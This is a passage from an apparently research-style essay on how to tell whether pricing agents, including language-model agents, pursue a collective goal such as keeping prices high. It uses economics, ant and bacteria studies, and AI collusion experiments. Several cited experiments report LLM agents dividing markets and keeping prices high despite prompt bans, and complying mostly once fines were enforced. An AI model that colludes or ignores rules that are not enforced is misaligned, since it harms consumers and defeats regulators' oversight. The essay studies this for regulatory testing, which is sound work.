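| What happens in the copy | Feedback on the price alone | Some part of the system predicts the rule's effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No announcement, no rule | No change | No change |
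| Rule without announcement | Correction after the price moves | Correction after the price moves |
| Announcement, then rule | Correction after the price moves | New means appear before the rule starts |
| Announcement, then withdrawal | No change | New means appear although the rule never starts |

The withdrawal should come late enough for preparations to have begun. Each copy should get only one announcement, because an agent that remembers the regulator backing down has reason to ignore the next one. Experimenters should also record whether the agents undo their preparations after the withdrawal. If they don't, the new means may have been worth adopting anyway, and the notice may only have prompted the agents to look for them.

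The investigator should also choose a rule that will disrupt the goal for a long time if the system waits to respond. According to *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in living things, acting in advance is most useful when responses take a long time. If an agent can restore the price within an hour of the rule starting, it has little reason to prepare, and the investigator can infer little from the absence of an early response. If changing its advertising contracts requires three weeks' notice, a system that waits until the rule starts will miss its target price for three weeks.

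Even an early response to an announcement may be a reaction to a familiar cue. When *E. coli* get hotter, they switch on genes for coping with low oxygen as well as heat. *The cognitive cell* explains that this looks like prediction because a swallowed bacterium warms up in the mouth before the oxygen runs out in the gut. But *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports that the link disappeared when researchers bred the bacteria under repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen.

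Selection can also create such a link. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) grew the bacteria for about 850 generations in surroundings that alternated between a sugar and a toxic herbicide, and anticipatory regulation evolved. It was enough that one condition reliably followed the other, and no bacterium had to work out what was coming.

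Training can do the same to a pricing agent, so the investigator needs a rule whose best preparation differs from the usual one. Firms that expect a price cap often raise their prices first, and a language model may well have picked up that habit from its training text. Suppose the regulator announces in January that it will cap each shop's March price at €75 minus that shop's average price in February. A shop that keeps charging €40 will face a cap of €35, and one that follows the habit and raises its price to €45 will face a cap of €30. To charge €40 in March, a shop has to average €35 or less in February. An agent that cuts its price in February has probably worked out what this rule does, though it may have done so purely for its own shop's profit.

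### Ants that clear the road

Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food home in teams. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that while some ants haul the load, others remove gravel from the path ahead of it. The researchers surrounded food with small beads near a wild nest and recorded 292 clearings in 25 trials. The ants mostly picked up beads about 4 cm from the food, on the side facing the nest, and dropped them about 5 cm away, which left a fairly open lane towards the nest.

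The clearing is useful. A large load took a median of 12.8 seconds to pass through an empty corridor and 182.3 seconds when the ants first had to clear it of beads. The ants also clear beads mainly when it helps. They cleared 259 beads in four trials with a large piece of food, but 12 in six trials with crumbs, which each ant can carry alone over the beads. The ants remove obstacles before the load arrives, so the behaviour seems to satisfy the definition of anticipation.

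Fonio and colleagues then looked for what prompts an individual ant to start clearing beads. In one closely tracked trial, only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the food. The number of other ants they had just met made no difference either. But for 97.2% of ants clearing their first bead, another ant had left a scent mark within 2 cm of the bead during the previous two seconds. Ants leave these marks to recruit others and to guide the load home. When the load was large, 77% of returning ants marked the ground, compared with 24% for crumbs. After its first bead, an ant often kept clearing without new marks, and one cleared 64 beads in a row.

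An ant can follow a rule like "if there is a fresh mark by this bead, move it", and the marks happen to lie where the load is likely to go. Two of the experiments resemble a withdrawn announcement. In the main trials, a pin held the food in place, and the ants cleared a lane for a load that never came. In another experiment, the researchers put out tuna oil, which ants can't haul as a team. It made 89.5% of them leave marks, and some ants also cleared beads. Tuna oil differs from cat food in other ways, and nobody applied the marking scent by itself, so this isn't a pure test of the marks. Still, the clearing is hard to explain if the ants were responding to an actual load.

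Fonio and colleagues conclude that no individual ant represents the purpose of the clearing, and that goal-directedness emerges in the group. They make a good case for the first claim. The second needs evidence that the group would stop clearing, or do something else, if clearing no longer helped. An experimenter could lay beads that the load needs, such as a bridge over a sticky patch, and see whether the ants leave them alone. If the ants removed the bridge, the better explanation would be a local habit that evolution has tuned to ordinary ground. The clearing would still involve prediction, but the prediction would lie in where the marks are placed and in an inherited response to them.

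### Traders who run for the exit

Stock exchanges often have circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall too far. Some economists think circuit breakers can cause halts through a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being unable to sell rush to sell before the halt as prices approach the threshold, and this pushes prices down to it.

For example, suppose selling early costs a trader €1 a share, while getting stuck in a halt costs €3. If nobody sells early, the chance of a halt is 20%, so holding costs €0.60 on average and everyone holds. If everyone else sells early, the chance is 80%, so holding costs €2.40 on average and the remaining trader should sell too. Both situations are equilibria, and a bad morning can move the market from the first to the second. Everyone then pays €1 instead of an average of €0.60, and the halt they all wanted to avoid becomes four times as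 likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a much fuller model, in which separate investors trade to share risk. It compares a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one without. Near the threshold, trading surges and prices become far more volatile, and the added volatility makes a halt more likely. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a different model and finds that the mere existence of the threshold draws the price towards it, and that tying the halt to volatility instead of price would weaken this effect.

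China is the best-known alleged case. Its market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that they failed to calm the market and describes a magnet effect near the trigger levels. But a sharply falling market is both volatile and close to the threshold whether or not it has a circuit breaker, and there was no second Chinese market without one for comparison.

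*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether price limits on single stocks and futures attract prices (the magnet effect) or cool trading down. It cites one study that found the magnet effect in Korean stocks and another that found the reverse in US Treasury bond futures. Chen and colleagues report that their data support their model, so the effect is plausible, but it is uncertain how much of the January selling it explains.

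If the effect is real, it is anticipation by the definition used here, because traders respond to a known rule before it has halted anything. It isn't an anticipatory counter-move, because it doesn't preserve the earlier outcome. Each trader is only trying to exit before the halt, but an observer who saw only the price might think the market was aiming for the halt, because the price moves toward the threshold, speeds up as it gets closer, and would probably move toward a different threshold if the exchange changed it.

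The kettle agents could produce the same kind of evidence. If they stop advertising in one another's regions two weeks before the weekly limit begins, including in the copies where the regulator later withdraws it, then feedback on the price can't fully explain the change. Something in the system has predicted what the rule would do, or has responded to a cue that used to come before such rules. That might be one agent, all five separately, or an engineer at the company that supplies them, and none of these requires the group to have a goal. A lack of early action wouldn't rule out a group goal either, since five agents jointly defending €40 might wait for the price to slip and then push it back up.

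## Decide whether the collective or its members made the move

Sellers who care only about their own profits can restore an old price that no seller or group is trying to reach. This is the most serious objection to the test, because its simple form would count such a market as a collective pursuing a goal.

In the duopoly, the independent firms each sell 30 units at 40 and earn 900. Suppose the regulator caps the listed price at 35 but doesn't restrict fees. Buyers will still pay 40 for these 60 units, so each firm lists at 35 and adds a fee of 5. A firm that left out the fee would sell the same 30 units at 35 and earn 750. Each firm therefore gains from adding the fee whatever the other does, and the total price stays at 40. If the regulator had also banned fees, the price would have fallen to 35 and each firm would have sold 32.5 units.

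This is re-routing, and it would also be an anticipatory counter-move if the firms set up their fees before the cap began. But neither firm is trying to keep the price buyers pay at 40. If a tax of 12 followed, the firms would raise the fee to 13 and buyers would pay 48, just as they would without the cap. The old price returned because the cap changed only how the charge was labelled, not buyers' willingness to pay or the cost of production. Joint maximisers would also get around the cap, with a fee of 20 that returned their price to 55, so the fee appears whether or not the firms share a goal.

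### The Lucas critique

Economists met a general form of this problem when governments began using statistical models of past behaviour to forecast the effects of policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models can't predict what a new policy will do. People choose their decision rules to suit their circumstances, so when a new policy changes those circumstances, people change their rules and the relationships in the old data no longer hold.

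The earlier equation for a system's dynamics, $x' = f(x, r)$, hides this step. A version closer to Lucas's would be

$$x' = f(x, r, \theta(r))$$

where $\theta$ describes how the members make decisions. An investigator who estimates $\theta$ under the old rules and then treats it as fixed will get the effect of a new rule wrong. In the duopoly, $\theta$ includes the size of the fee, which was zero in all the past data. If it stayed at zero, the cap would lower the price by 5. Because the firms choose it again under the new rule, the cap does nothing.

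In one of Lucas's examples, suppliers see the price of their own product but can only estimate prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each supplier mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for its own product and produces more. Past data will therefore show higher output when inflation is higher. But if a government permanently raises inflation to get more output, suppliers come to expect the inflation. Output then returns to normal, and the policy fails even though the suppliers share no aim.

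By default, we should therefore expect competent, selfish agents to adapt to a new rule. Lucas's argument doesn't imply that the old outcome will return, since the same firms that get around a cap let their price rise under a tax. Lucas also held that outsiders can forecast people's responses better when policy follows a clearly explained rule than when it is a series of unannounced decisions. This is a reason to announce the rule in this test, although doing so also lets selfish members prepare for it.

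### Members, operators and the collective

A counter-move can come from the members, the people who operate or retrain them, or the collective. These explanations predict different results when the investigator isolates part of the system.

| Possible source | What the investigator does | What would support this explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member | Places a copy of one agent among scripted rivals that never make the move | The agent still makes the move and earns more by it |
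| An operator or vendor | Locks the software and prompts in some copies of the market but not in others | The move appears only where people can still change the agents |
| The collective | Changes what one member earns while holding that member's behaviour fixed | Other members change their behaviour although their own earnings don't depend on the change |

The fee in the duopoly would fit the first row, since it earns a firm 150 more even if its rival never charges one. Dates often help in checking whether operators made the move. If the kettle agents all start charging for delivery on the day their vendor releases an update, and shops with a different vendor don't, the vendor is the most likely source of the change. A vendor that takes a percentage of all five shops' sales also has its own reason to keep prices high. The market would then be serving the vendor's goal rather than a collective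 one.

These sources can also combine, as when a vendor trains agents to increase one another's profits. Attributing the move to the collective requires separate evidence, because an investigator who finds no member or operator behind it may have missed one.

### Do members pay for the group's outcome?

One kind of evidence is a member giving up profit to preserve the group's outcome. When the two firms hold the price at 55 by selling 22.5 units each, firm one could earn about 127 more in a period by raising its output to 33.75. That would lower the price to 43.75 and cost firm two about 253.

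A firm may hold back now to earn more later, even though this looks like a sacrifice. If firm two would retaliate permanently, as in the earlier repeated game, a purely selfish firm gains about 886 in total by holding back when its discount factor is 0.9, but loses about 52 when it is 0.4.

The investigator therefore has to remove the future reward before calling restraint a sacrifice. In a simulation, they can tell firm one that the market closes after the next period, or let it sell extra units without firm two ever finding out. A selfish firm that understands either condition should sell 33.75 units. This test works only with agents that can use the information, which rules out frozen pricing tables.

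An agent may also leave profit untouched because it doesn't know how to get it, rather than out of loyalty. In the 2026 audit of Q-learning agents, most failed to find a plan that would have earned them more against their partners. One control is to offer the agent another profit of 127 that is just as hard to find but costs the other members nothing. If it takes this one and leaves the harmful one, ignorance is a less likely explanation. The agent could still be following a fairness rule from its own training or prompt, which would be a fact about that agent rather than about the group.

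### New roles and a shared objective

Members of a group with a goal might also take on new roles that make sense only together, but selfish members adjust to one another too. When the regulator taxed firm one and subsidised firm two by 6 per unit, the independent firms moved to outputs of 24 and 36, a division of labour that nobody intended. Policies can also depend on a particular partner without any shared goal, as the re-matched Q-learning agents showed.

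The investigator should predict how far the roles will change. Joint maximisers would close firm one and have firm two make 48 units. Their total profit would be 2,304 per period, compared with 1,872 for independent firms, but firm one would earn nothing instead of the 576 it could earn independently. Firm one would prefer independent competition, so the threat of returning to it can't explain why firm one accepts the closure. The investigator would still need to look for side payments, a common owner or a harsher threat, such as firm two flooding the market.

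The investigator can also compare how well a shared objective and separate ones predict the members' behaviour. One simple model has each firm maximise its own profit plus $w$ times its rival's. With equal costs and no tax, each firm then makes

$$q = \frac{90}{3 + w}$$

which is 30 units when $w = 0$ and 22.5 when $w = 1$. The investigator estimates $w$ under the old rules and uses it to predict outputs under the new ones. A model with $w$ near 1 has to beat the selfish alternatives, including patient firms that fear retaliation, on data that nobody used to fit it. A good fit on its own means little, since Slade's fictitious objective also fits two independent firms perfectly.

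### Grouping decisions into agents

Kenton and colleagues count agents more directly. They first use the two checks described earlier to link each decision to the variables it serves for their own sake. They then count each group of decisions and goals connected by these links, directly or indirectly, as one agent. Two firms are two agents if each firm's output serves only its own profit, but one agent if each output serves both profits.

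To test whether firm one sets its output to support firm two's profit, the investigator has to change how that profit is determined while keeping firm two's behaviour fixed. Suppose they freeze firm two's output at 22.5 units, whatever firm one does, and give firm one time to learn this. They then tax away all of firm two's profit.

| What drives firm one | Its output with firm two frozen | Its output after the tax on firm two |
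| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own profit, however patient it is | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| The firms' joint profit after tax | 22.5 | 33.75 |
| Habit | 22.5 | 22.5 |

A selfish firm expands as soon as it learns that firm two can't retaliate, and the tax makes no difference to it. A firm that cares about joint profit holds back until firm two has no profit left to protect. The experiment therefore excludes repeated-game self-interest better than the sacrifice test does. A firm defending a price of 55 would look like a firm acting from habit, so the investigator should also lower demand. If buyers were willing to pay 10 less for every unit, the firm defending the price would cut its output to 12.5, while the firm acting from habit would stay at 22.5.

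The grouping step can wrongly merge separate agents that have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person without being told what the person wants. Since the two share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this result incorrect and suggest that a future version might separate such agents by checking whether their decision rules depend on each other. For now, the procedure would count five kettle agents as one if each vendor had told its agent to maximise the industry's profit, even if the five were separate systems.

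The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In a reinforcement learning design called actor-critic, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. A detailed model treats them as two agents. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice, so neither has reward as its goal. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

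The pair in this example pursues something that neither part pursues separately, but anyone who knew both parts and how they were connected could predict everything the pair did. Collective goal pursuit therefore has to mean that the members' aims, considered one at a time, don't explain the outcome. If the definition also required that the outcome be unpredictable from the members and their connections together, no group would meet it.

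### How a group can have its own judgments

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar position in their book *Group Agency*. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has motives for how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. They argue that some groups meet these conditions. They think facts about the members fix all the facts about the group, so they don't believe in a group spirit. But the group can depend on its members in such a complicated way that its view on a question can differ from that of most members.

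Suppose three pricing agents will stop advertising only if a new rule will bind and stopping would keep the price up. The first agent believes both claims, the second believes only that the rule will bind, and the third believes only that stopping would keep the price up. If they vote on each claim separately, both pass two to one and the group stops advertising, but a direct vote on whether to stop fails two to one. A group that always votes on the reasons first will have a consistent policy that most of its members think is wrong.

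List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can meet four requirements at once:

- it works for every combination of consistent member views;
- it always gives the group complete and consistent views;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it treats every question in the same way.

Any three are compatible, and they recommend giving up the last one, as the agents do when they settle the reasons before the conclusion. The reviewer objects that individuals still choose the procedure, which limits the group's independence.

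On this account, an investigator should look for a mechanism that forms the group's judgments, such as a vote, a shared file or a message channel. List and Pettit regard a joint intention to pursue a shared goal as the basic way to form a group agent, and nobody has found anything like it among the kettle agents. List and Pettit also want organisations designed so that members don't gain by putting their own advantage ahead of the group's. A cartel designed this way would reward its members for complying, so the sacrifice test would miss its group goal because no member would be sacrificing anything.

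The account was written with people in mind, but List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares group agents with AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that pursue goals. The reviewer also distinguishes two questions a member might ask. When its rival sells 22.5 units, a firm that asks "What should I do?" should sell 33.75, but if both firms ask "What should we do?", each should sell 22.5. With language models, an investigator can search the written reasoning for both questions, although the text may not show what drove the decision.

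### Measuring coordination among language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to determine from behaviour alone whether a population is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust alike, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so they do better by responding differently from one another.

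The measure looks for synergy, meaning information about the future that the agents' actions carry together but not separately. Let $V_t$ be the group's total error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ agent $k$'s guess. Mutual information, $I$, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. The main whole-group score is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

If $S$ is positive, the group's present state predicts its next state better than the members' separate contributions can account for.

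In the duopoly, this score can be higher for independent, selfish firms than for a cartel. Suppose random shocks leave each independent firm's output at 28 or 32, with equal probability, and each firm then makes its best response to the other's current output. The current total predicts the next total exactly and gives 1.5 bits of information about it. Each firm's output alone gives 0.5 bits, so $S$ is 0.5. Now suppose the firms are a cartel that always moves both outputs up or down together, and the current total again predicts the next one. The total gives 1 bit, but each firm's output gives the same bit. The score subtracts that bit twice, so $S$ is −1.

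Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules of the game and some advice on guessing, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. On average, $S$ was above zero under all three. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a 5% significance test, which is fewer than chance should produce. The strong evidence came from pooling the groups, which a regulator usually can't do because it has only one market to examine.

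The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, and the roles were most distinct when the agents also thought about each other. Only the groups whose agents did both had errors that could be reliably predicted one step ahead from three agents' combined guesses. A third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair could predict, so the coordination was mostly pairwise. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

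Some of the results depend heavily on the analysis. Riedl usually sorted the guesses into low and high, but also tried three categories. With three categories and a simple correction for trends over time, pairwise synergy appeared under the first two prompts but not the third. With a stricter comparison against simulated agents that each followed a fixed search rule, it appeared only under the third. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that such findings depend on the chosen parts, target, timescale and definition of redundancy, and that no definition is best for every purpose.

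Riedl also instructed every agent to help its group reach the number and, in the third prompt, to complement the other agents. Each agent's own instructions can therefore explain why it pursued the group's target. Riedl says that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and can arise in very simple systems. In the kettle market, measuring synergy could help an investigator find new roles after a rule change, but not determine whose goal those roles serve. It would be especially helpful for finding roles if the investigator also checked whether the pattern disappears after shuffling which agent did what.

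### How much each finding should count

Bayes' rule gives the investigator a way to combine these findings. The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real markets. Suppose the investigator starts with a 10% probability that the group is pursuing the old price. They expect the price to return after the rule change in 80% of markets where a group pursues it and in 30% of the others. If it returns, the probability becomes

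$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

The return of the price more than doubles the probability, but an explanation without a group goal is still over three times as likely. Now suppose the investigator also finds a costly sacrifice. Among markets where the price has returned, they expect to find one in 60% of those with a group goal and 5% of those without. The probability rises to

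$$\frac{0.23 \times 0.6}{0.23 \times 0.6 + 0.77 \times 0.05} \approx 0.78$$

If they look for a sacrifice and find none, it falls to about 11%, close to where it started.

Most of the rise from 23% to 78% depends on the 5% figure, which assumes that the investigator has ruled out retaliation, side payments and agents that overlooked the profit. If markets without a group goal passed the sacrifice test 30% of the time, the same finding would raise the probability only to 37%.

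## What rule-change experiments with AI agents have found

Several research teams have built simulated markets with AI agents running the firms and compared the outcomes under different rules. They mostly wanted to find rules that make such markets more competitive, so their experiments cover only parts of the test. In their main comparisons, each market ran under the same rules throughout. "Relocation" here therefore means that separate groups of agents settled at different outcomes, not that one settled group moved when its rules changed.

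### Bans and warnings

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two firms that both sell products A and B. Firm one can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm two has the opposite costs. If the firms together sell $Q$ units of a product, its price is $100 - Q/2$. Every round, each model chooses how much A and B to make. It sees past results and its own notes but can't message its rival.

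If each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, it would make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to produce and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for 63.3. If the firms instead divide the market, each selling only the product it makes more cheaply, the price is 70 and each firm's profit per round rises from 1,444 to 1,800. The researchers therefore gave each run a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the single-round outcome. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others, with 90 runs per condition.

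With no rules against collusion, the mean tier was 3.10 and half the runs reached tier 4, which the researchers call severe. In a second condition, the prompt prohibited coordinating with the rival, dividing up the products and restricting output to raise prices. It also said the firms' decisions might be monitored, but nobody enforced the ban. The mean tier fell only slightly, to 3.02, and 44% of runs were severe. The change differed greatly between models. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

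The agents kept dividing the market after the ban, but this would also be expected in an ordinary equilibrium. The ban changed what the agents read without changing demand, costs or profits, so an agent that divided the market because it was profitable had the same reason to continue.

A warning seems to have had more effect on prices in Garra's experiment, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in a duopoly with a competitive price of 1.473. In one treatment, the prompt said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, though none followed. Agents whose prompt stressed profitability charged 1.582 on average with the warning and 1.730 without it. Agents whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged 1.453 with the warning and 1.398 without it, so both groups were closer to the competitive price when warned.

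If these shifts are real, the agents were responding to the announcement alone, which makes Garra's warning a version of the false announcement in the rule-change protocol. But each combination of prompt and treatment had only seven runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Garra's text threatened penalties, whereas the ban in the other study mentioned only scrutiny and monitoring. Because the two studies also used different models, they don't show whether threats work better than bans.

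### Fines and damages

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' third condition, a program checked the firms' outputs for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could eventually suspend it. Before each decision, the agents read a notice that listed what the program monitored, gave their current status and explained how to regain good standing.

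The researchers based this design on a simple condition for deterrence:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, $S$ is the expected loss from that sanction and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain per round from colluding. In this market, a firm gains 356 per round from a complete division. A fine of 35% would take 630 of its profit of 1,800. As the only sanction, this fine would deter the firm only if $p$ were at least 0.56. With a fine of 100%, $p$ would need to be only 0.20. Firms that care only about their own profits will comply if the condition holds.

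The mean tier fell to 1.82, and only 5.6% of runs were severe. The mean fell in all six pairings of models, so the result doesn't depend on any one pairing. This relocation is evidence against the idea that the agents were committed to dividing the market whatever it cost them. They could still have been maximising joint profit, because a pair with that goal would also stop once the expected fines exceeded the gain.

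The agents could read about the penalties from the first round, but the threat alone didn't make them follow the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines (almost five per run) and 12 suspensions. Some agents may have learned only from being fined, and others may have found that dividing the market was still worthwhile.

The outcome measure also has a problem, because the tier depends on specialisation and concentration, two of the signals that the program penalised. Suppose each firm starts from the single-round outcome and cuts its output of both products by a quarter, at a different time from its rival. Market shares and specialisation end up unchanged, so the run scores 0. But the price rises from 63.3 to 72.5, higher than in the divided market, and each firm earns 1,588 instead of 1,444.

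The agents could have re-routed in this way without the tier showing it. Total profits were 16% lower than in the condition without rules, but the fines came out of those profits, so we can't infer from the drop what happened to prices.

The tier can also be too harsh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues copied their market from an earlier study, in which each firm often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This split counts as severe market division, but with 85 units of each product on sale, the price is 57.5, below the competitive level. Future experiments of this kind should report prices alongside market shares.

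Garra reports prices and tested an unannounced penalty. Each period, the simulated regulator updated a running total of each firm's overcharges, giving older ones gradually less weight. It multiplied this total by a probability of detection, which rose with the market's recent prices, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had worked out why it was lower.

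Garra's formula implies that the most profitable steady price under the damages rule, for a pair with a shared profit goal, is about 1.65. At that price, each firm would keep about 26.9 per period after damages, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The table compares this price with the prices the agents charged, averaged over the last 50 of 300 periods. It includes a fourth treatment, which added a third seller.

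| Treatment | Independent firms, single round | Pair maximising joint profit | Agents with the profitability prompt | Agents with the undercutting prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Damages | 1.473 | about 1.65 | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Third seller | 1.389 | 1.563 | 1.325 | 1.290 |

Under damages, the agents with the profitability prompt settled much closer to the price for independent firms than to the price for a joint maximiser. By charging 1.508 instead of 1.65, each gave up about 3 in profit per period. This is some evidence against a shared profit goal, and it is more informative than the fall in price alone, because the price should fall whether or not the agents share that goal.

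It isn't strong evidence, though. The agents had to discover the penalty by trial and error, and it depended on average prices over 25 periods, so they may never have found the best price. They also charged less than the joint-profit price when there was no penalty.

Garra also counted sentences about price wars in the agents' plans. It found 1,610 with no intervention, 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the third seller, and concludes that all three interventions reduced such sentences. However, the first count seems to come from 42 runs and each of the others from 14. If so, the counts per run are about 38, 36, 48 and 11, and only the third seller clearly reduced them. Damages would then have lowered prices while the agents wrote about price wars more often, which is a reason to measure agents' behavior directly rather than infer it from their plans.

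### Adding and replacing sellers

Garra's third seller picked a random price each period, between about 1.43 and 1.52, close to the old competitive level. An extra seller makes competition tougher, so the predicted prices fall for both independent firms and joint maximisers. The agents' prices did relocate, but they fell below both predictions, and none of the 14 runs ended above the new competitive price. The new seller took customers from the agents and also disrupted how they responded to each other, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

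In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) replaced sellers instead of adding one. GPT-4 agents ran five firms with market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. In three runs of 300 periods, the average price was 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms produced less than they would have in a competitive market, and the smallest produced more.

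The researchers then put a program in control of the largest firm, or the two largest. The program chose the most profitable response to its rivals' previous outputs. They ran each version three times. The price fell when the program controlled one firm, and fell nearly to the competitive level when it controlled two.

A program like this never retaliates or limits its output for the sake of other firms. If retaliation was keeping the price up, we should expect the price to fall, as it did. But a group defending the high price might not have been able to stop the fall. If we scale the competitive price to 1 and total output at that price to 100 units, the two programs produce 60 units and the other three firms produce 40. In the researchers' model, the two programs would produce about 69 units at a price of 1.2. To keep the price there, the other three firms would have to cut their combined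 output to about 14 units, and they would earn less than they do at the competitive price. We can therefore infer little about what they wanted from their failure to do this.

The joint-profit hypothesis gives a fairer test. If the three remaining agents were maximising their combined profit, they would leave all production to the one with the lowest costs, and the price would settle about 10% above the competitive level. Deshpande and Jacobson describe the price as close to competitive, which fits separate aims better than a shared one, although three runs are too few to be confident.

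The paper argues that the agents in the unregulated markets restricted output deliberately, rather than failing to find the most profitable option. One reason it gives is that the agents nearly always invested close to the best amount. But that amount was almost always the maximum allowed, which is a much easier choice than how much to produce. The paper also shows that output would have reached the competitive level within a few periods if all the agents had switched to best responses, but this establishes only that the competitive outcome was within reach.

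In two-firm markets, GPT-4 found the competitive output in all three runs against a best-response program, so it could solve the problem, at least when its rival behaved predictably. When it played against itself, prices ranged from about 10% to over 80% above the competitive level.

Changes to payoffs or to the set of sellers lowered prices or reduced market division in all of these experiments, while bans and warnings had weaker or less consistent effects. We should expect this if the agents respond to incentives. The experiments don't show whether fines or new sellers work better, because the result depends on how large the fines are and how the new seller behaves. Garra set the level of damages by judgement, and a harsher formula might have lowered prices as much as the third seller did.

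### Taking turns on a platform

The closest result to re-routing in this literature is an older one about Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Calvano and colleagues studied. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examined an online marketplace that can choose which products its customers see. The algorithms could get around a simple rule that gives more exposure to sellers that cut their prices by taking turns being the seller that customers saw and splitting the industry's profits. The paper found that lowering prices substantially may require rules that also depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules disrupted the algorithms' ability to take turns and split profits.

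An earlier draft, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), gives figures for two algorithms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, averaged over 1,000 repetitions of each setting. The average price was 1.682 without a platform rule and about 7% lower, roughly 1.56, when all customers saw only the cheapest product. Customers were still worse off, because the lower price didn't make up for having less choice.

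Under the stronger rule, a seller that won the display kept it for the next period unless it raised its price or a rival undercut it by more than 0.3. When 96% of customers saw only the favoured product, the price was roughly 1.38, about 18% lower than without a rule.

Selfish sellers can take turns without sharing a goal. Suppose the visible seller earns $\pi$ in a period and the hidden one earns nothing. The seller whose turn it is to wait could slightly undercut the other and earn about $\pi$ now, but the other would retaliate and neither would earn anything afterwards. If it waits, it earns $\pi$ in every second period, starting with the next one. At discount factor $\delta$, that is worth

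$$\delta\pi + \delta^3\pi + \delta^5\pi + \dots = \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta^2}$$

which is more than $\pi$ if $\delta$ is above about 0.62. The simulations used 0.95. The sellers could also charge the same high price and let the platform pick one of them at random, which only requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.5. Taking turns is therefore one of several equilibria that patient, selfish sellers could reach under the simple rule.

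The new rule led new algorithms to a different stable pattern. This resembles re-routing, because the sellers still kept prices above the competitive level and shared the profits, but in a new way. However, the researchers trained the algorithms from scratch under each rule, so no pair lost one way of keeping prices high and then found another. The price under the simple rule was also somewhat lower than before. The pattern may not have been strictly an equilibrium, since the 2026 audit found that trained Q-learning agents often miss profitable deviations.

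The stronger rule is more useful for the test than the simple one because it removes the threat that makes selfish sellers wait their turn. A seller that undercuts once can keep the customers, and its rival has to cut its price by more than 0.3 to win them back. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the protected margin is large enough and all customers see one product, selfish sellers can't sustain any price above cost, however patient they are.

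A pair of sellers that cared only about joint profit would not have this difficulty. The rule doesn't force either seller to undercut the other, so they could keep charging the joint-profit price, which would be about 1.80 if customers saw only one product. The algorithms charged about 1.38. This is probably the clearest evidence in any of these experiments against a shared profit goal, although it comes from simple algorithms, not today's most capable pricing agents.

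When Johnson and colleagues applied the stronger rule to all customers instead of 96% of them, the price jumped back up. They attribute the jump to a learning problem, though it could look as if the algorithms had found a way around the rule. The hidden seller sold nothing across a wide range of prices, so it couldn't learn which price changes would help. The jump disappeared when the algorithms could also observe which seller had the advantage. An investigator who sees a price persist under a new rule should therefore check whether the agents' results still depend on what they do.

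### Changing what the agents see

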